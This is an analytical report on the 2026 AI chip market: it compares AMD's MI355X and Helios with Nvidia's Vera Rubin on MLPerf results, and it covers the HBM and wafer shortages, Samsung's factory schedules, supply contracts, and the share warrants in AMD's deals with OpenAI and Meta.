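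HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a cluster of 512 AMD MI355X GPUs finished first on DeepSeek-R1 in both the offline setting and the "server" setting, where requests arrive at irregular intervals and must be answered within a time limit. The largest Nvidia systems in the test had 288 GPUs, so AMD, with 78% more, could have finished first even if each of its GPUs was considerably slower. The result does show that AMD's software can keep 512 GPUs working on one job, which many had doubted.

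Nvidia's 72-GPU Vera Rubin system was 95% faster than its GB300. The GB300 also led on GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open model, among both 72-GPU and eight-GPU systems. AMD's hardware beat Nvidia's GB200 on Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model.

The previous round, in April, allows a closer comparison of single machines. StorageReview reports AMD's figures for the MI355X on Llama 2 70B as a percentage of the speed of Nvidia's B300:

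| Setting | MI355X compared with B300 |
|---|---|
| Offline | 92% |
| Server | 93% |
| Interactive, with a stricter time limit | 104% |

AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's B300 both have 288 gigabytes of memory and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so much of the difference in their results here should come from arithmetic speed and software. AMD was at most 8% behind on the Llama 2 70B test. But that model came out in 2023, and engineers have had years to tune it. It also fits on a single GPU, so the test hardly uses the links between GPUs, where the MI355X was much weaker than the B300.

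The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) says the April results are only partly comparable, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel chose different models, settings and system sizes, and each promoted the numbers that favoured it. Taekim notes in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that Google did not take part. Google's custom chips may be Nvidia's strongest competition in inference, but without Google's results the benchmark can't show whether they are.

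### How much inference depends on CUDA

The best argument for AMD is that most operators now use serving software such as vLLM or SGLang instead of writing their own inference programs. This software loads a model, groups requests into batches and manages the key-value caches. Its maintainers write the GPU-specific code, which every operator can then use. AMD says that vLLM, SGLang and the AI library PyTorch already run on the MI455X.

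In the April round of MLPerf, the open-source software company Red Hat submitted results from both Nvidia and AMD GPUs using the same serving software, vLLM and a companion program called llm-d. An operator using this software can add AMD machines without rebuilding its service, and its customers need not know which GPU handled their requests.

Getting software to run on a chip is easier than getting it to run well, though. The fastest programs depend on kernels, small routines that engineers tune for one type of GPU. Nvidia credits part of Vera Rubin's performance to a kernel for DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts models and to software that reuses earlier work when several requests begin with the same instructions. Software improvements alone made Nvidia's existing hardware up to 1.6 times as fast between the April and September rounds, according to HardverFokusz.hu, a gain twice the size of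 AMD's claimed lead.

Nvidia uses this record as a selling point. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, promises that further work on CUDA will keep making Vera Rubin faster after customers have bought it. If so, CUDA affects cost per token, and a buyer who cares only about cost still has reason to prefer the maker whose software improves fastest.

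But companies other than Nvidia can improve it. Red Hat's entry for Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images as well as text, used open-source serving software on Nvidia's B200 and was 50% faster in the server setting than the best result on the newer B300. Some of that work, such as better batching, should carry over to AMD's GPUs, but the kernels have to be rewritten.

OpenAI's Triton reduces the rewriting by letting engineers write a kernel once in a fairly general form, which a compiler then translates for each maker's GPU. AMD and OpenAI are using Triton with ROCm to prepare OpenAI's models for Helios. For a developer as large as OpenAI, this work is worth doing even if it takes a large team, because it processes so many tokens that a small saving on each adds up. A smaller company is more likely to wait until the standard software runs well on AMD's chips.

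ROCm therefore seems good enough for widely used models on standard serving software, but less dependable for new or unusual ones. Training is more demanding because developers change their programs constantly and a fault can spoil weeks of work. Only Nvidia's platform had results on every test in the November round of MLPerf's training benchmark. The shift to inference weakens the protection CUDA gives Nvidia, mostly among the largest buyers, who can afford to do the conversion themselves.

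### Fast links between GPUs

Nvidia's hardware gives it a separate advantage in running large models. When a model's experts are on different GPUs, each token's data must travel to the GPUs that hold the right experts, and the results must come back before the next layer can begin. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers. Generating 50 tokens a second allows 20 milliseconds per token, or about a third of a millisecond per layer, for reading memory, doing the arithmetic and exchanging data. A slow link between GPUs would use up most of that time.

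AMD was far behind in linking GPUs until Helios. Its MI355X systems linked eight GPUs at full speed, while Nvidia's racks linked 72. In Helios, all 72 GPUs can reach each other in a single hop, according to *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026). Each GPU has 3.6 terabytes per second of link bandwidth, compared with 1.08 for the MI355X and the 3 that Nvidia now lists for Rubin.

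AMD's own figures suggest how much this limited its performance. The company says the MI455X produces 34 times as many tokens as the MI355X on DeepSeek V4 Flash, but its memory bandwidth is only 2.9 times as high. Improvements in arithmetic, links and software must account for the rest, and the older system may have done especially badly when generating tokens quickly for each user, as the GB300 did in Nvidia's comparison.

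On paper, Helios removes the disadvantage, but its links use a new combination of the UALink standard and Ethernet, while Nvidia has been refining NVLink for years. An offline test of DeepSeek-R1 with large batches gives the system time to hide network delays. Serving a large model to many agents quickly is more demanding, and AMD's published evidence for Helios's performance on that task is still mostly modelling.

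Even a real lead of 30% may not last long. Nvidia advertises that Vera Rubin cuts the cost per token to one-tenth that of its previous-generation GB200. The improvement is probably smaller for most customers, but if it is anywhere near that size, a chipmaker that releases a new generation a few months late loses more than it gains from a 30% lead within a generation.

### Chips built only for inference

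Nvidia's inference chip, the Groq LP30, goes into racks called Groq 3 LPX. The chip avoids the bandwidth limit by keeping parameters in memory on the processor, which is far faster than HBM but holds only 500 megabytes per chip. An operator would need about 670 chips to store DeepSeek V3, so Nvidia pairs them with GPUs.

Nvidia projects that the combination will produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt for models with a trillion or more parameters. Its examples range from a free service to one that charges $150, presumably per million tokens. The gains are likely to be largest for the most expensive services, where users pay for very fast answers and GPUs can't use large batches. It is still unclear how many customers will pay such prices.

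AMD is responding through a partnership with Cerebras, which makes a processor the size of an entire silicon wafer that also keeps its data in memory on the chip. The two companies plan to combine this processor with Helios, using Cerebras for fast responses and AMD's GPUs for volume. AMD repeated the plan with its August results but gave no speed, price or delivery date. AMD has also agreed to buy Taalas, which would give it an inference chip of its own. Nvidia is ahead in this part of the market because its Groq chip is already in production.

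The shift to inference may help custom chips more than it helps AMD. A company such as Google knows which models it will serve and roughly how many requests they will get, so it can design a chip without the features that only other customers need. It can also write software for a few models instead of thousands, and it doesn't pay Nvidia's or AMD's profit margin on the processor. Morgan Stanley's forecast that Google will need almost as much HBM as Nvidia in 2027 suggests that custom chips are already benefiting on a large scale. Helios gives AMD a better chance of selling to operators without their own chips than any of its earlier products did.

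## Whether money can buy more chips during the shortage

Money spent during a shortage can add production, usually some years later, or it can get one buyer a larger share of what suppliers already make. Samsung's spending on plants mostly adds production. AMD's and Nvidia's commitments to their suppliers do some of both, but for 2027 they mainly determine who gets the parts.

### Which parts are short

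Memory is probably the hardest part to get. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, a Korean report of Samsung's call with analysts, says that by late October the company had sold all the HBM it expects to make in 2027, at the prices it wanted, and customers were still asking for more. HBM makers negotiate prices privately with each buyer, so there is no list price. But Samsung's chip division kept 72% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit, which gives some idea of what buyers are paying.

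| Part | How short it is | When supply should ease |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Samsung's 2027 output is sold out | after 2028, on Samsung's forecast |
| Ordinary memory | Samsung has little to spare beyond its existing contracts | after 2028, on Samsung's forecast |
| Wafers for advanced processors | orders exceed capacity at Samsung and, by Son In-joon's account, at TSMC | no date, but Samsung is equipping its first Taylor factory |
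| Advanced packaging and substrates | AMD and Nvidia are both working with suppliers to get more | no date |
| Server CPUs | tight in the first half of 2026 and still tight in August | 2027, on AMD's forecast |

Server CPUs ran short because much of the demand was unforecast, as Lisa Su told analysts in August, according to StatementDog's transcript. AMD arranged more wafers, packaging and substrates, and the extra CPUs began to arrive within the year. This kind of shortage can end quickly because the factories already exist.

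It is harder to get more wafers on the newest processes. Su said that building up capacity on a new process is always challenging, but that AMD needs fewer 2-nanometre wafers than it otherwise would because it builds its processors from several dies and uses the newest process for only some of those dies.

Samsung's foundry can't offer much relief at present, so it looks less useful as a quick alternative to TSMC. The company expects its production lines at 8 nanometres and below to run at more than 100% of capacity, presumably by exceeding their rated output for a while. If AMD placed a foundry order now, Samsung would have to delay another customer's order or make AMD wait for new lines.

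### Why HBM leaves less ordinary memory

Because HBM and ordinary memory both begin as DRAM wafers, a maker with a fixed number of wafers has to divide them between the two. HBM uses far more of a wafer for each gigabyte. The vertical wires and extra circuits take up space, so each die is larger for the same capacity. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad joint can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of going on properly, only

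0.99¹² ≈ 89%

of the stacks work.

Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E needed about three times as many wafers as the same amount of DDR5. At that rate, a maker that moves 10% of its wafers from DDR5 to HBM loses DDR5 equal to 10% of its total output and gains HBM equal to only about 3.3%, so its total output falls by almost 7%.

A Helios rack has 31 terabytes of HBM. By Micron's ratio, the wafers used to make that HBM could have supplied ordinary memory for about 5,800 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. The ratio for HBM4 may well be higher, and the next generations will probably raise it further. Samsung told analysts that HBM4E and HBM5 have larger dies and need more steps to lay down their metal wiring, which it gave as one reason to expect tight supply in 2028.

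The two prices also push each other up. When ordinary memory becomes expensive, a maker gives up more profit on each wafer it moves to HBM, so it wants a higher price for HBM too. Buyers of AI systems therefore compete with buyers of phones and PCs, even though they buy different parts.

AMD is on both sides of this competition. In August it said it was planning for a weaker PC market because of memory and component costs. 박 reported that its PC and gaming revenue then fell 8% in the third quarter, to $3.72 billion. Some of that fall, though, was due to an ageing generation of games consoles.

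### How long spending takes to become output

Building the shell of a new chip plant and its clean room, where filters keep dust away from the wafers, commonly takes around two years. Installing and adjusting the machines can take most of another year, and the companies that make them have waiting lists. Engineers then run test wafers until enough of the chips work. After that, the customer tries samples in its own product, as Nvidia did with Samsung's HBM4 before buying in volume.

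Even then, output starts low. Yield, the share of chips that work, usually rises over the first several quarters as engineers find the causes of faults. A line whose yield rises from 60% to 75% produces a quarter more working chips with no new machines. Su called Helios highly complex and said its yields should keep improving over its first few quarters.

Samsung's first factory in Taylor has fallen well behind schedule. Samsung announced it in November 2021 and planned to open it in the second half of 2024. In October 2026, almost five years after the announcement, the company said that the clean room was operating and that equipment had started to arrive. Production for customers had not yet begun. The delay isn't a fair measure of how fast Samsung can build, because the company had trouble finding customers for the plant and had little reason to hurry before Tesla signed its contract in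 2025.

Samsung's plan to start the second Taylor factory by the end of 2026 and have it running by 2030 allows three years if it means the beginning of 2030 and four if it means the end. Using the rough durations above, the schedule would look like this:

| Stage | Likely period |
|---|---|
| Shell and clean room | 2027 and 2028 |
| Machines installed and adjusted | 2029 |
| Test wafers and customers' approval | late 2029 and early 2030 |
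| Yield rising toward a normal level | 2030 and 2031 |

The plan is realistic but has little slack. AMD intends to release the MI600 series in 2028, so if it keeps to one generation a year, the factory will open two generations later. Its output will come too late to affect the contest between Helios and Vera Rubin.

Samsung also sounded less definite about the project in October. 권 reports that the company told analysts it was reviewing ways to expand foundry capacity, including building another factory, but gave no site or construction date. Samsung may have meant a plant beyond the second Taylor factory. If it meant the second Taylor factory itself, it had gone from firmly planning the factory to only considering it, with two months left to start work.

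Taylor is a foundry site, so it won't relieve the memory shortage. New memory capacity has to come mostly from South Korea, where the nearest large addition is the fifth production line at Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. Samsung restarted work on it in November 2025 and planned then to begin operating it in 2028. High memory prices give Samsung a strong reason to finish sooner, but it would be surprising if the line opened early enough to add much to supply in 2027. The first plant in the Gwangju cluster would open in 2030 or 2031 if construction began in 2027 and took as long as Samsung has allowed for the second Taylor factory.

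### What can still arrive by 2027

Samsung can install more machines in clean rooms that are finished or nearly finished, and it presumably spent some of the 27 trillion won that went to chip facilities in the third quarter of 2026 on this. It can also upgrade old lines and improve yields. It plans to begin mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and raise output in the second half. HBM4E will be a better product, but customers won't necessarily get many more gigabytes, because its larger dies use up some of the added capacity.

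The quickest relief may come from designs that use less memory. Su told analysts in August that medium-sized models might gain little from the MI455X's full memory, and that AMD could reduce it for customers who wanted that. The MI450X does that by using eight HBM4 stacks instead of twelve, so the same supply of stacks is enough for

12 ÷ 8 = 1.5 times

as many accelerators, and AMD doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a factory. The eight-layer stacks that Nvidia is considering for Rubin Ultra would save memory dies in a similar way, again at the cost of less memory per chip.

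### How companies without factories reserve supply

AMD and Nvidia can't build their own memory plants or foundries soon enough to help, so they use contracts. A buyer can commit to a fixed quantity over several years, often with an obligation to pay even if it takes less. It can also pay part of the price in advance, which gives the supplier cash to expand. Some buyers pay for machines in the supplier's factory in return for the right to buy those machines' output first. Each method shifts some of the risk of overbuilding from the supplier to the buyer.

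Samsung has been signing such contracts quickly. In July it had long-term memory agreements with five large data-centre companies. By October it had agreements with ten large customers, including makers of phones, cars and networking equipment, and was negotiating with another ten. It told analysts that existing customers were already asking to extend their agreements and buy more, and that it didn't have much more to sell them. Samsung wants long-term contracts to cover 60% to 70% of its memory capacity in 2030. A company that comes late will have to compete for the remaining 30% to 40%, probably at that year's market price.

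Nvidia committed a great deal of money early. In late August it had $279 billion in purchase commitments, of which $160 billion (57%) was for memory, going by the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. By November its supply commitments had reached $390 billion, according to Schilling in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that commitments to suppliers and customers together came to $540 billion. The other $150 billion is presumably promised to customers and doesn't reserve any parts.

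The size of the supply commitments is easier to judge against what Nvidia spends on making its products. At its forecast revenue and gross margin for the quarter to January, about $130 billion and 71.5%, the direct cost of the products will be

130 × 0.285 ≈ $37 billion.

At that rate, $390 billion would last more than ten quarters. If costs grew by 12% a quarter, the rate Nvidia expects for its revenue, the money would last about seven quarters, until the summer of 2028. The contracts don't all run for the same period, and some of the money may pay for capacity instead of finished parts. Still, Nvidia has evidently reserved supply well beyond 2027, and for a much larger business than it has now.

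AMD would need about $80 billion of commitments to match Nvidia's in proportion to its costs. Its actual total is probably much smaller. The earlier estimate was about $31 billion, though that was only a guess based on relative size. AMD also has much less cash for prepayments. It held $13.1 billion at the end of June, whereas Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter alone. If a supplier asks for money up front, Nvidia can easily outbid AMD.

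This is less of a handicap than it looks from the totals, because AMD needs far fewer parts. Memory makers also have a good reason to keep supplying AMD, since they would rather not depend on one enormous customer. AMD would have trouble if Helios sold much better than planned and it needed more HBM during 2027, because Samsung has none left to sell for that year. Nvidia has bought large quantities but still pays the higher prices. Shilov reports that higher costs have led Nvidia to change its own pricing for the financial year that begins in early 2027.

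### Samsung's forecast of a wider gap

Samsung's July forecast that the gap between supply and demand would widen in 2027 can't be confirmed yet, but the company's later statements are at least as strong. In October it predicted record spending on AI infrastructure in 2027 and said demand would far exceed supply, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Fortune's *AI's insatiable appetite for chips* (2026) also reports that Samsung expects demand to stay ahead of supply through 2027. Citing several market-research firms, Samsung now expects tight supply to last into 2028.

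Samsung has an interest in predicting a long shortage, because customers who expect one are more likely to sign multi-year contracts at high prices. Selling out a year ahead isn't unusual in this industry. SK Hynix had sold its 2026 output by October 2025. The requests for extra HBM after Samsung sold out are more informative, but they can overstate demand, because buyers in a shortage often ask several suppliers for the same parts and drop the surplus orders once they have enough.

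Nvidia's behaviour is better evidence, since it has to pay for what it reserves. Its purchase commitments grew by 40% between August and November. Higher prices account for some of that growth, and longer contracts may too, but a company that expected memory to be plentiful in 2027 would have little reason to commit so much money now. The forecast looks likely to hold for HBM and ordinary memory, but it may not hold for every part of an AI system, because AMD expects server CPUs to be easier to get in 2027 than in 2026.

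### AMD's assurance about its supply

Su told analysts in August that AMD had "supply to more than meet the guidance" it had given for 2027. She said the company had a very clear view of the HBM that memory makers had allocated for the year, and that she also felt good about wafers, packaging and substrates.

So far the results support her on CPUs. Kovar reports that server sales more than doubled in the third quarter, well ahead of the more than 80% growth AMD had expected for the second half of 2026. AMD had forecast that server CPU revenue would grow more than 70% in 2027, but by November it said revenue could double, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). Some of this growth comes from higher prices, but Su said the number of CPUs grew faster than their average price in the second quarter, so AMD was clearly getting more chips from its suppliers. Total third-quarter revenue was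 $13.4 billion, slightly above the top of AMD's forecast range.

For accelerators, the assurance is still mostly untested, because the large deliveries come in 2027. Su went to Seoul in October to secure more HBM. She may have wanted extra in case customers ordered more than planned, which fits her August comments about possible growth beyond the guidance, or AMD may have had less HBM than she implied. The MI450X is also consistent with both explanations. I don't favor either on this evidence alone, but AMD raised its CPU forecast and kept promising large accelerator growth after the trip, which would be strange if it had failed to secure enough memory.

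Su said the range of AMD's possible sales in 2027 would depend on how quickly operators could bring new data-centre capacity into use. If she is right, extra HBM would help AMD only where a customer had a building with enough power for the racks.

### Whether Helios shipped on schedule

In August AMD said Helios was in production and would start shipping before the end of September, with volume rising in the fourth quarter and again in early 2027. On the November call Su said AMD had begun shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter. According to 杨 (2026), in *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*, the first Helios racks were running at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. AMD appears to have kept to its August schedule, although racks that were running by early November could have arrived in October.

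The first deliveries were small. Su said the racks were running customers' models and workloads, while Reuters, as cited by 박, said Meta was testing early systems, which can both be true of a first batch. AMD's data-centre revenue rose by about $1.8 billion from the second quarter to the third, and some of that came from CPUs. Unless sales of older accelerators fell sharply, Helios and the MI455X brought in less than $1.8 billion. According to Shilov, Vera Rubin brought Nvidia $20 billion in its first quarter, more than twice AMD's revenue from all its data-centre products.

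Su puts AMD's revenue at tens of billions of dollars for each gigawatt of accelerators. Even at $10 billion, the bottom of that range, $1.8 billion would correspond to less than 0.2 gigawatts. To deliver the roughly three gigawatts planned for 2027, AMD and its partners have to average 0.75 gigawatts a quarter, about four times the most they could have delivered in the third quarter of 2026. Server makers are due to add their own deliveries in the fourth quarter, and Anthropic is due to start installing its first gigawatt in the first half of 2027.

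## Whether the spending will pay for itself

Samsung is paying for its new chip plants out of profit and has a great deal left over. AMD is also covering its own spending, but its free cash flow shrank sharply in the third quarter.

| 2026 | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, revenue | 171.5 trillion won | 195.3 trillion won |
| Samsung, operating profit | 89.5 trillion won | 107.4 trillion won |
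| of which chips | 89.2 trillion won | 106.5 trillion won |
| AMD, revenue | $11.5 billion | $13.4 billion |
| AMD, operating profit | $2.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| AMD, free cash flow | $1.56 billion | $0.55 billion |

### Samsung's profit and its payout

At its third-quarter rate, Samsung's chip division needs only

76.8 ÷ 106.5 × 92 ≈ 66 days

to earn, before tax, its whole 2026 budget for chip facilities. Samsung can therefore afford this year's spending whatever happens next. But a plant begun now will sell most of its chips after 2028, and its return depends on prices then.

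Samsung's phone, television and appliance division lost 800 billion won in the third quarter, partly because of high memory prices, Nam reports. Cheaper memory would help that division, but by far less than the chip division would lose.

In August the board estimated that Samsung would return 90 to 110 trillion won to shareholders for 2026. Its previous record was 20.3 trillion, in 2020 (Lee, 2026, *Samsung Electronics plans record shareholder return of up to $79.6 bil*). The plan follows from a promise to pay out half of Samsung's free cash flow from 2024 to 2026, which is the cash left after paying for its plants. Samsung paid 9.8 trillion won in dividends for 2024, and about 19.5 trillion in dividends and share buybacks for 2025. If all these returns count toward the half, Samsung expects free cash flow of about 240 to 280 trillion won over the three years, most of it from 2026.

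On 29 October the board approved the first large part, a dividend of 30 trillion won, or 4,601 won a share, payable on 27 November. It left the total unchanged and put off until late January the decision on how to return the other 55 to 75 trillion won.

### Where AMD's cash went

AMD's free cash flow was $2.57 billion in the first quarter, $1.56 billion in the second and $0.55 billion in the third. The latest fall was almost two thirds (Dina, 2026, *AMD earnings*). Rising inventory is a much better explanation for it than capital expenditure, because AMD spent less on equipment in the third quarter than in the second. AMD's stock of parts and products grew from $8.5 billion to $11.5 billion in three months, according to 东方财富网.

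Growing inventory can mean that products aren't selling. FinancialContent's *AMD (NASDAQ:AMD) surprises with Q3 sales, stock soars* (2026) treats AMD's inventory growth as the one worry in a good quarter. AMD held enough inventory for 169 days of sales, up from 152. Its revenue has now grown for 13 quarters in a row, compared with the 8 to 10 typical of an upswing in the chip industry.

That measure compares the stock with the sales of the quarter just ended, which is misleading for a company about to sell much more. AMD forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an adjusted gross margin of 55%, so the products it sells will cost about $7.65 billion. Against those sales, the stock is enough for

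11.5 ÷ 7.65 × 91 ≈ 137 days.

The same calculation for June, using AMD's third-quarter sales, gives about 131 days. So AMD has mostly been buying parts in proportion to the growth it expects. If Helios deliveries were delayed, AMD would be left with a lot of expensive parts that suit only a few products.

AMD's equipment spending looks easy to justify. It spent about $1.85 billion on property and equipment in nine months, and its quarterly data-centre operating profit rose by nearly as much over the year to September, from $1.1 billion to $2.9 billion. Its $6 billion of investments in Anthropic and Meta is harder to fund, since its free cash flow for the nine months was only $4.7 billion. AMD has the cash to cover them, but it could not make many more investments of that size without borrowing or selling shares.

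### How investors reacted

AMD's shares rose more than 7% on 4 August before the company published its second-quarter results, then lost the whole gain in after-hours trading (SiliconANGLE, *AMD more than doubles its data center revenue, but its stock falls*, 2026). Sharma (*AMD postQ*, 2026) blames the fall on capital expenditure of $808 million, when analysts had expected $309 million.

Investors had other reasons to sell. AMD had only narrowly beaten expectations, and it forecast $13 billion for the third quarter when some analysts had hoped for more than $14 billion. Its shares had also just risen 7% in anticipation of good news, so they had further to fall if the news was good but not exceptional.

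In November, by contrast, the shares rose more than 5% after hours, even though free cash flow was far lower and capital expenditure was still about double what analysts had once expected for a quarter. Analysts had by then raised their third-quarter estimates of capital expenditure by 120% and cut those of free cash flow by 47%, so neither figure was a shock. This suggests that investors had objected in August mainly to the surprise. The November forecast of $17 billion was also well above the $16.2 billion analysts expected. Some of the rise may also have been relief. Intel's shares had fallen more than 30% the previous Friday, Wheatley reports, after a weak forecast that raised doubts about the whole industry.

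Samsung's and SK Hynix's shares may also have fallen in late July for reasons besides spending plans and Chinese competition. Kim reports that SK Hynix, whose shares fell more than 9% in one day, had missed profit forecasts, and that small investors often drive sharp swings in the South Korean market.

Samsung's shares fell again on 29 October, by 4.13% to 232,000 won, although its operating profit of 107.4 trillion won beat the 105.7 trillion that Xinhua said the market expected. Nam attributes this fall to the payout, because investors already knew about the 30 trillion won and had hoped to learn more about the rest. Net profit also disappointed, at about 75 trillion won against a forecast of 89 trillion cited by 每日经济新闻. Neither the payout nor the profit shortfall, as explanations for the fall, has much to do with new plants.

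The level of the two share prices tells more about what investors expect than these daily movements do. Samsung's dividend implies that it has about 6.5 billion shares, which at 232,000 won are worth roughly 1,500 trillion. That is five times its third-quarter net profit at an annual rate:

1,500 ÷ (75 × 4) ≈ 5.

The same calculation for AMD, using a market value of $762 billion and an adjusted profit of $3.47 billion, gives 55. Investors evidently expect AMD's profit to multiply and Samsung's to fall far. AMD could therefore grow quickly and still disappoint them, while Samsung's shareholders could do well even if memory prices dropped a fair amount.

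### What AMD's customers have promised

AMD's growth in 2027 and after depends largely on three agreements. In October 2025, the company announced that OpenAI would install 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators over several years, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026. Meta made an agreement of the same size in February 2026, and Anthropic made its own agreement in the summer.

| Customer | What the customer and AMD have agreed | What depends on milestones |
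|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | purchase of 6 gigawatts, beginning with 1 | rights to as many as 160 million AMD shares |
| Meta | purchase of 6 gigawatts, beginning with 1 | rights to as many as 160 million AMD shares |
| Anthropic | installation of "up to" 2 gigawatts; AMD to invest $5 billion | no share rights announced |

The words "up to" in AMD's description of the Anthropic agreement set a maximum, and AMD announced no minimum order or penalty for buying less. It also lists the deployment among the forward-looking statements that may not come true. Anthropic may well have placed firm orders for the first gigawatt, because installation is due to start in the first half of 2027, but the second is much less certain. AMD's obligation is clearer, because it has committed $5 billion. If each gigawatt costs at least $10 billion, the low end of Su's "tens of billions", two would cost Anthropic at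 least $20 billion, and AMD's money would cover at most a quarter of that.

The OpenAI and Meta agreements are firmer about the total, but neither announcement set out what a customer would owe if it stopped buying after the first gigawatt. AMD would presumably have some protection for chips it had already made to order, but less for the wafers and memory it had reserved for later deliveries. If demand fell, AMD would have to sell those parts to someone else, write them off or renegotiate with its suppliers. In its August release, AMD names the loss of a significant customer and the company's own obligations under guarantees and leases as risks to its results.

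### How a warrant works as a discount

OpenAI and Meta each hold a warrant, a right to buy AMD shares at a fixed price, in this case one cent each. The warrants vest, or become usable, in blocks as each customer's purchases rise from the first gigawatt to the sixth. AMD's share price must also reach set levels, up to $600 for OpenAI's last block, and the customer must meet technical and commercial milestones.

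Suppose that a customer buys $10 billion of chips and receives warrants for 10 million shares. The real cost of the chips then depends on what the shares are worth:

| AMD's share price | Value of the shares | Real cost of the chips | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1 billion | $9 billion | 10% |
| $200 | $2 billion | $8 billion | 20% |
| $500 | $5 billion | $5 billion | 50% |

AMD still receives the full $10 billion in cash. Its existing shareholders pay for the discount, because they own a smaller part of the company afterwards. If both warrants vested completely, AMD would issue 320 million new shares on top of the 1,632 million it had in June, and the two customers would own

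320 ÷ 1,952 ≈ 16%

of the company.

The real discount may be very large. Divided evenly, each warrant comes to about 27 million shares per gigawatt, worth around $13 billion at AMD's share price of about $484 just before the November results. If a gigawatt brings AMD $30 billion, that is a discount of 43%. When AMD and OpenAI signed, the shares cost about $165, and the same calculation gave 15%. The actual blocks may not be equal, and some may never vest, but the agreements have become far more generous since then.

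AMD's shares have almost tripled from their price before the OpenAI agreement. If the two agreements caused much of that rise, giving up a sixth of the company would be a good bargain for shareholders. But some of the rise certainly came from demand for server CPUs, which AMD could sell without giving away any shares.

The discount is also easy to overlook. 东方财富网 reports that the warrants reduce AMD's profit under standard accounting rules, but not its adjusted profit or free cash flow. Most analysts forecast adjusted profit, so a reader who follows only that figure will think AMD is selling accelerators at higher prices than it is.

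A customer that stops buying gets no further shares, so AMD's shareholders are not diluted for orders that never come. But the warrants would be least effective if demand for AI chips fell, which is when AMD would most need the orders. AMD's share price would almost certainly fall too, so the remaining shares would be worth less, and OpenAI and Meta might not receive them at all if the price conditions were not met. Both companies would then lose much of their reason to keep ordering from AMD.

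### The memory cycle

Samsung's main risk is the price of memory. A memory plant is expensive to build but comparatively cheap to run, so its owner usually keeps it running even when prices are poor. Supply therefore falls slowly after demand drops. Customers make the price swings worse by stocking up during a shortage, in case they can't get enough later, and then using those stocks instead of ordering more when the shortage ends.

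This happened after the pandemic. People had bought large numbers of PCs and phones in 2020 and 2021, and demand dropped in 2022 while manufacturers still had plenty of memory in stock. TrendForce's contract price for a standard 8-gigabit DRAM chip fell 68%, from $4.10 in September 2021 to $1.30 two years later. Samsung resisted cutting production until April 2023, and its chip division lost about 15 trillion won that year.

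| Third quarter | Samsung's operating profit, whole company |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 15.8 trillion won |
| 2022 | 10.8 trillion won |
| 2023 | 2.4 trillion won |
| 2024 | 9.1 trillion won |
| 2025 | about 12.2 trillion won |
| 2026 | 107.4 trillion won |

The 2022 figure comes from Han, in *[2nd Report] Samsung Electronics Posts Q3 Revenue of 76 Trillion KRW*, and the 2021 figure follows from the 31.7% fall that Han reports. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from Hwang, in *Samsung flags Q3 earnings shock; chip head apologizes for weak results*. As that title suggests, the recovery was slower than investors had hoped. These totals hide part of the chip losses because they include profits from phones and other products.

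Nearly all of the extraordinary rise since 2025 comes from prices. Samsung's memory revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 140.7 trillion won, 427% more than a year earlier, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*. Samsung cannot have made five times as much memory with much the same factories. If it shipped 30% more, which would be a good year, its average price rose to

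5.27 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 4 times

the earlier level. Part of that reflects a shift toward costlier products such as HBM.

A fall of 68% from today's prices would therefore leave them about 30% above those of late 2025, so a repeat of the last downturn doesn't require memory to become unusually cheap. With the same sales volume and costs, the chip division's quarterly profit would be

106.5 − 0.68 × 140.7 ≈ 11 trillion won,

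about a tenth of what it is now. That would be 44 trillion won a year, compared with the 76.8 trillion budgeted for chip facilities in 2026. Samsung could probably go on building, because its costs include depreciation on older plants, which uses no cash, and because it has saved a lot during the boom. But payouts of anything like 100 trillion won would stop, and the new plants would add depreciation of their own just as revenue fell.

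### Whether long contracts make this cycle different

Samsung replies that it has sold much of its output in advance through long-term contracts, whereas in the last cycle its customers could stop ordering. Kim suggests the first five data-centre companies to sign might be Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

The protection a contract gives depends on how it sets the price. Suppose a customer agrees to buy 100 units of memory a year when the price is $10, and the market price then drops to $4.

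- If the contract fixes the price, the customer pays $1,000 for memory worth $400 and bears the whole loss of $600.
- If the price follows the market, the customer pays $400 and Samsung bears the loss, although it still sells every unit.
- If the contract sets a minimum price of $7, the customer pays $700 and each side loses $300.

Long-term agreements for ordinary memory have usually fixed the quantity but left the price to be renegotiated regularly. Such agreements would keep Samsung's plants busy in a downturn but do little for its profit. The new contracts may well be stricter, because customers have had little bargaining power in 2026, but neither Kim nor Nam reports any prices, quantities or penalties. Samsung's HBM sales for 2027 are better protected because it has agreed on both prices and volumes.

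Even a strict contract protects Samsung only if the customer honours it. A customer paying $10 for something its competitors buy for $4 will ask for new terms, and Samsung would have to weigh the money it is owed against future orders from one of the world's largest buyers. Suppliers in this position often accept a lower price in return for a longer contract, which would spread out Samsung's loss and give it time to slow its building.

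Many of today's contracts could run out just as new supply arrives. A three-year contract signed in 2026 ends in 2029 and a four-year one in 2030, and Samsung's first plant at Gwangju could open at about that time. Samsung hopes to have most of its 2030 memory capacity under contract, but customers will be much less eager to sign once they see new plants nearing completion.

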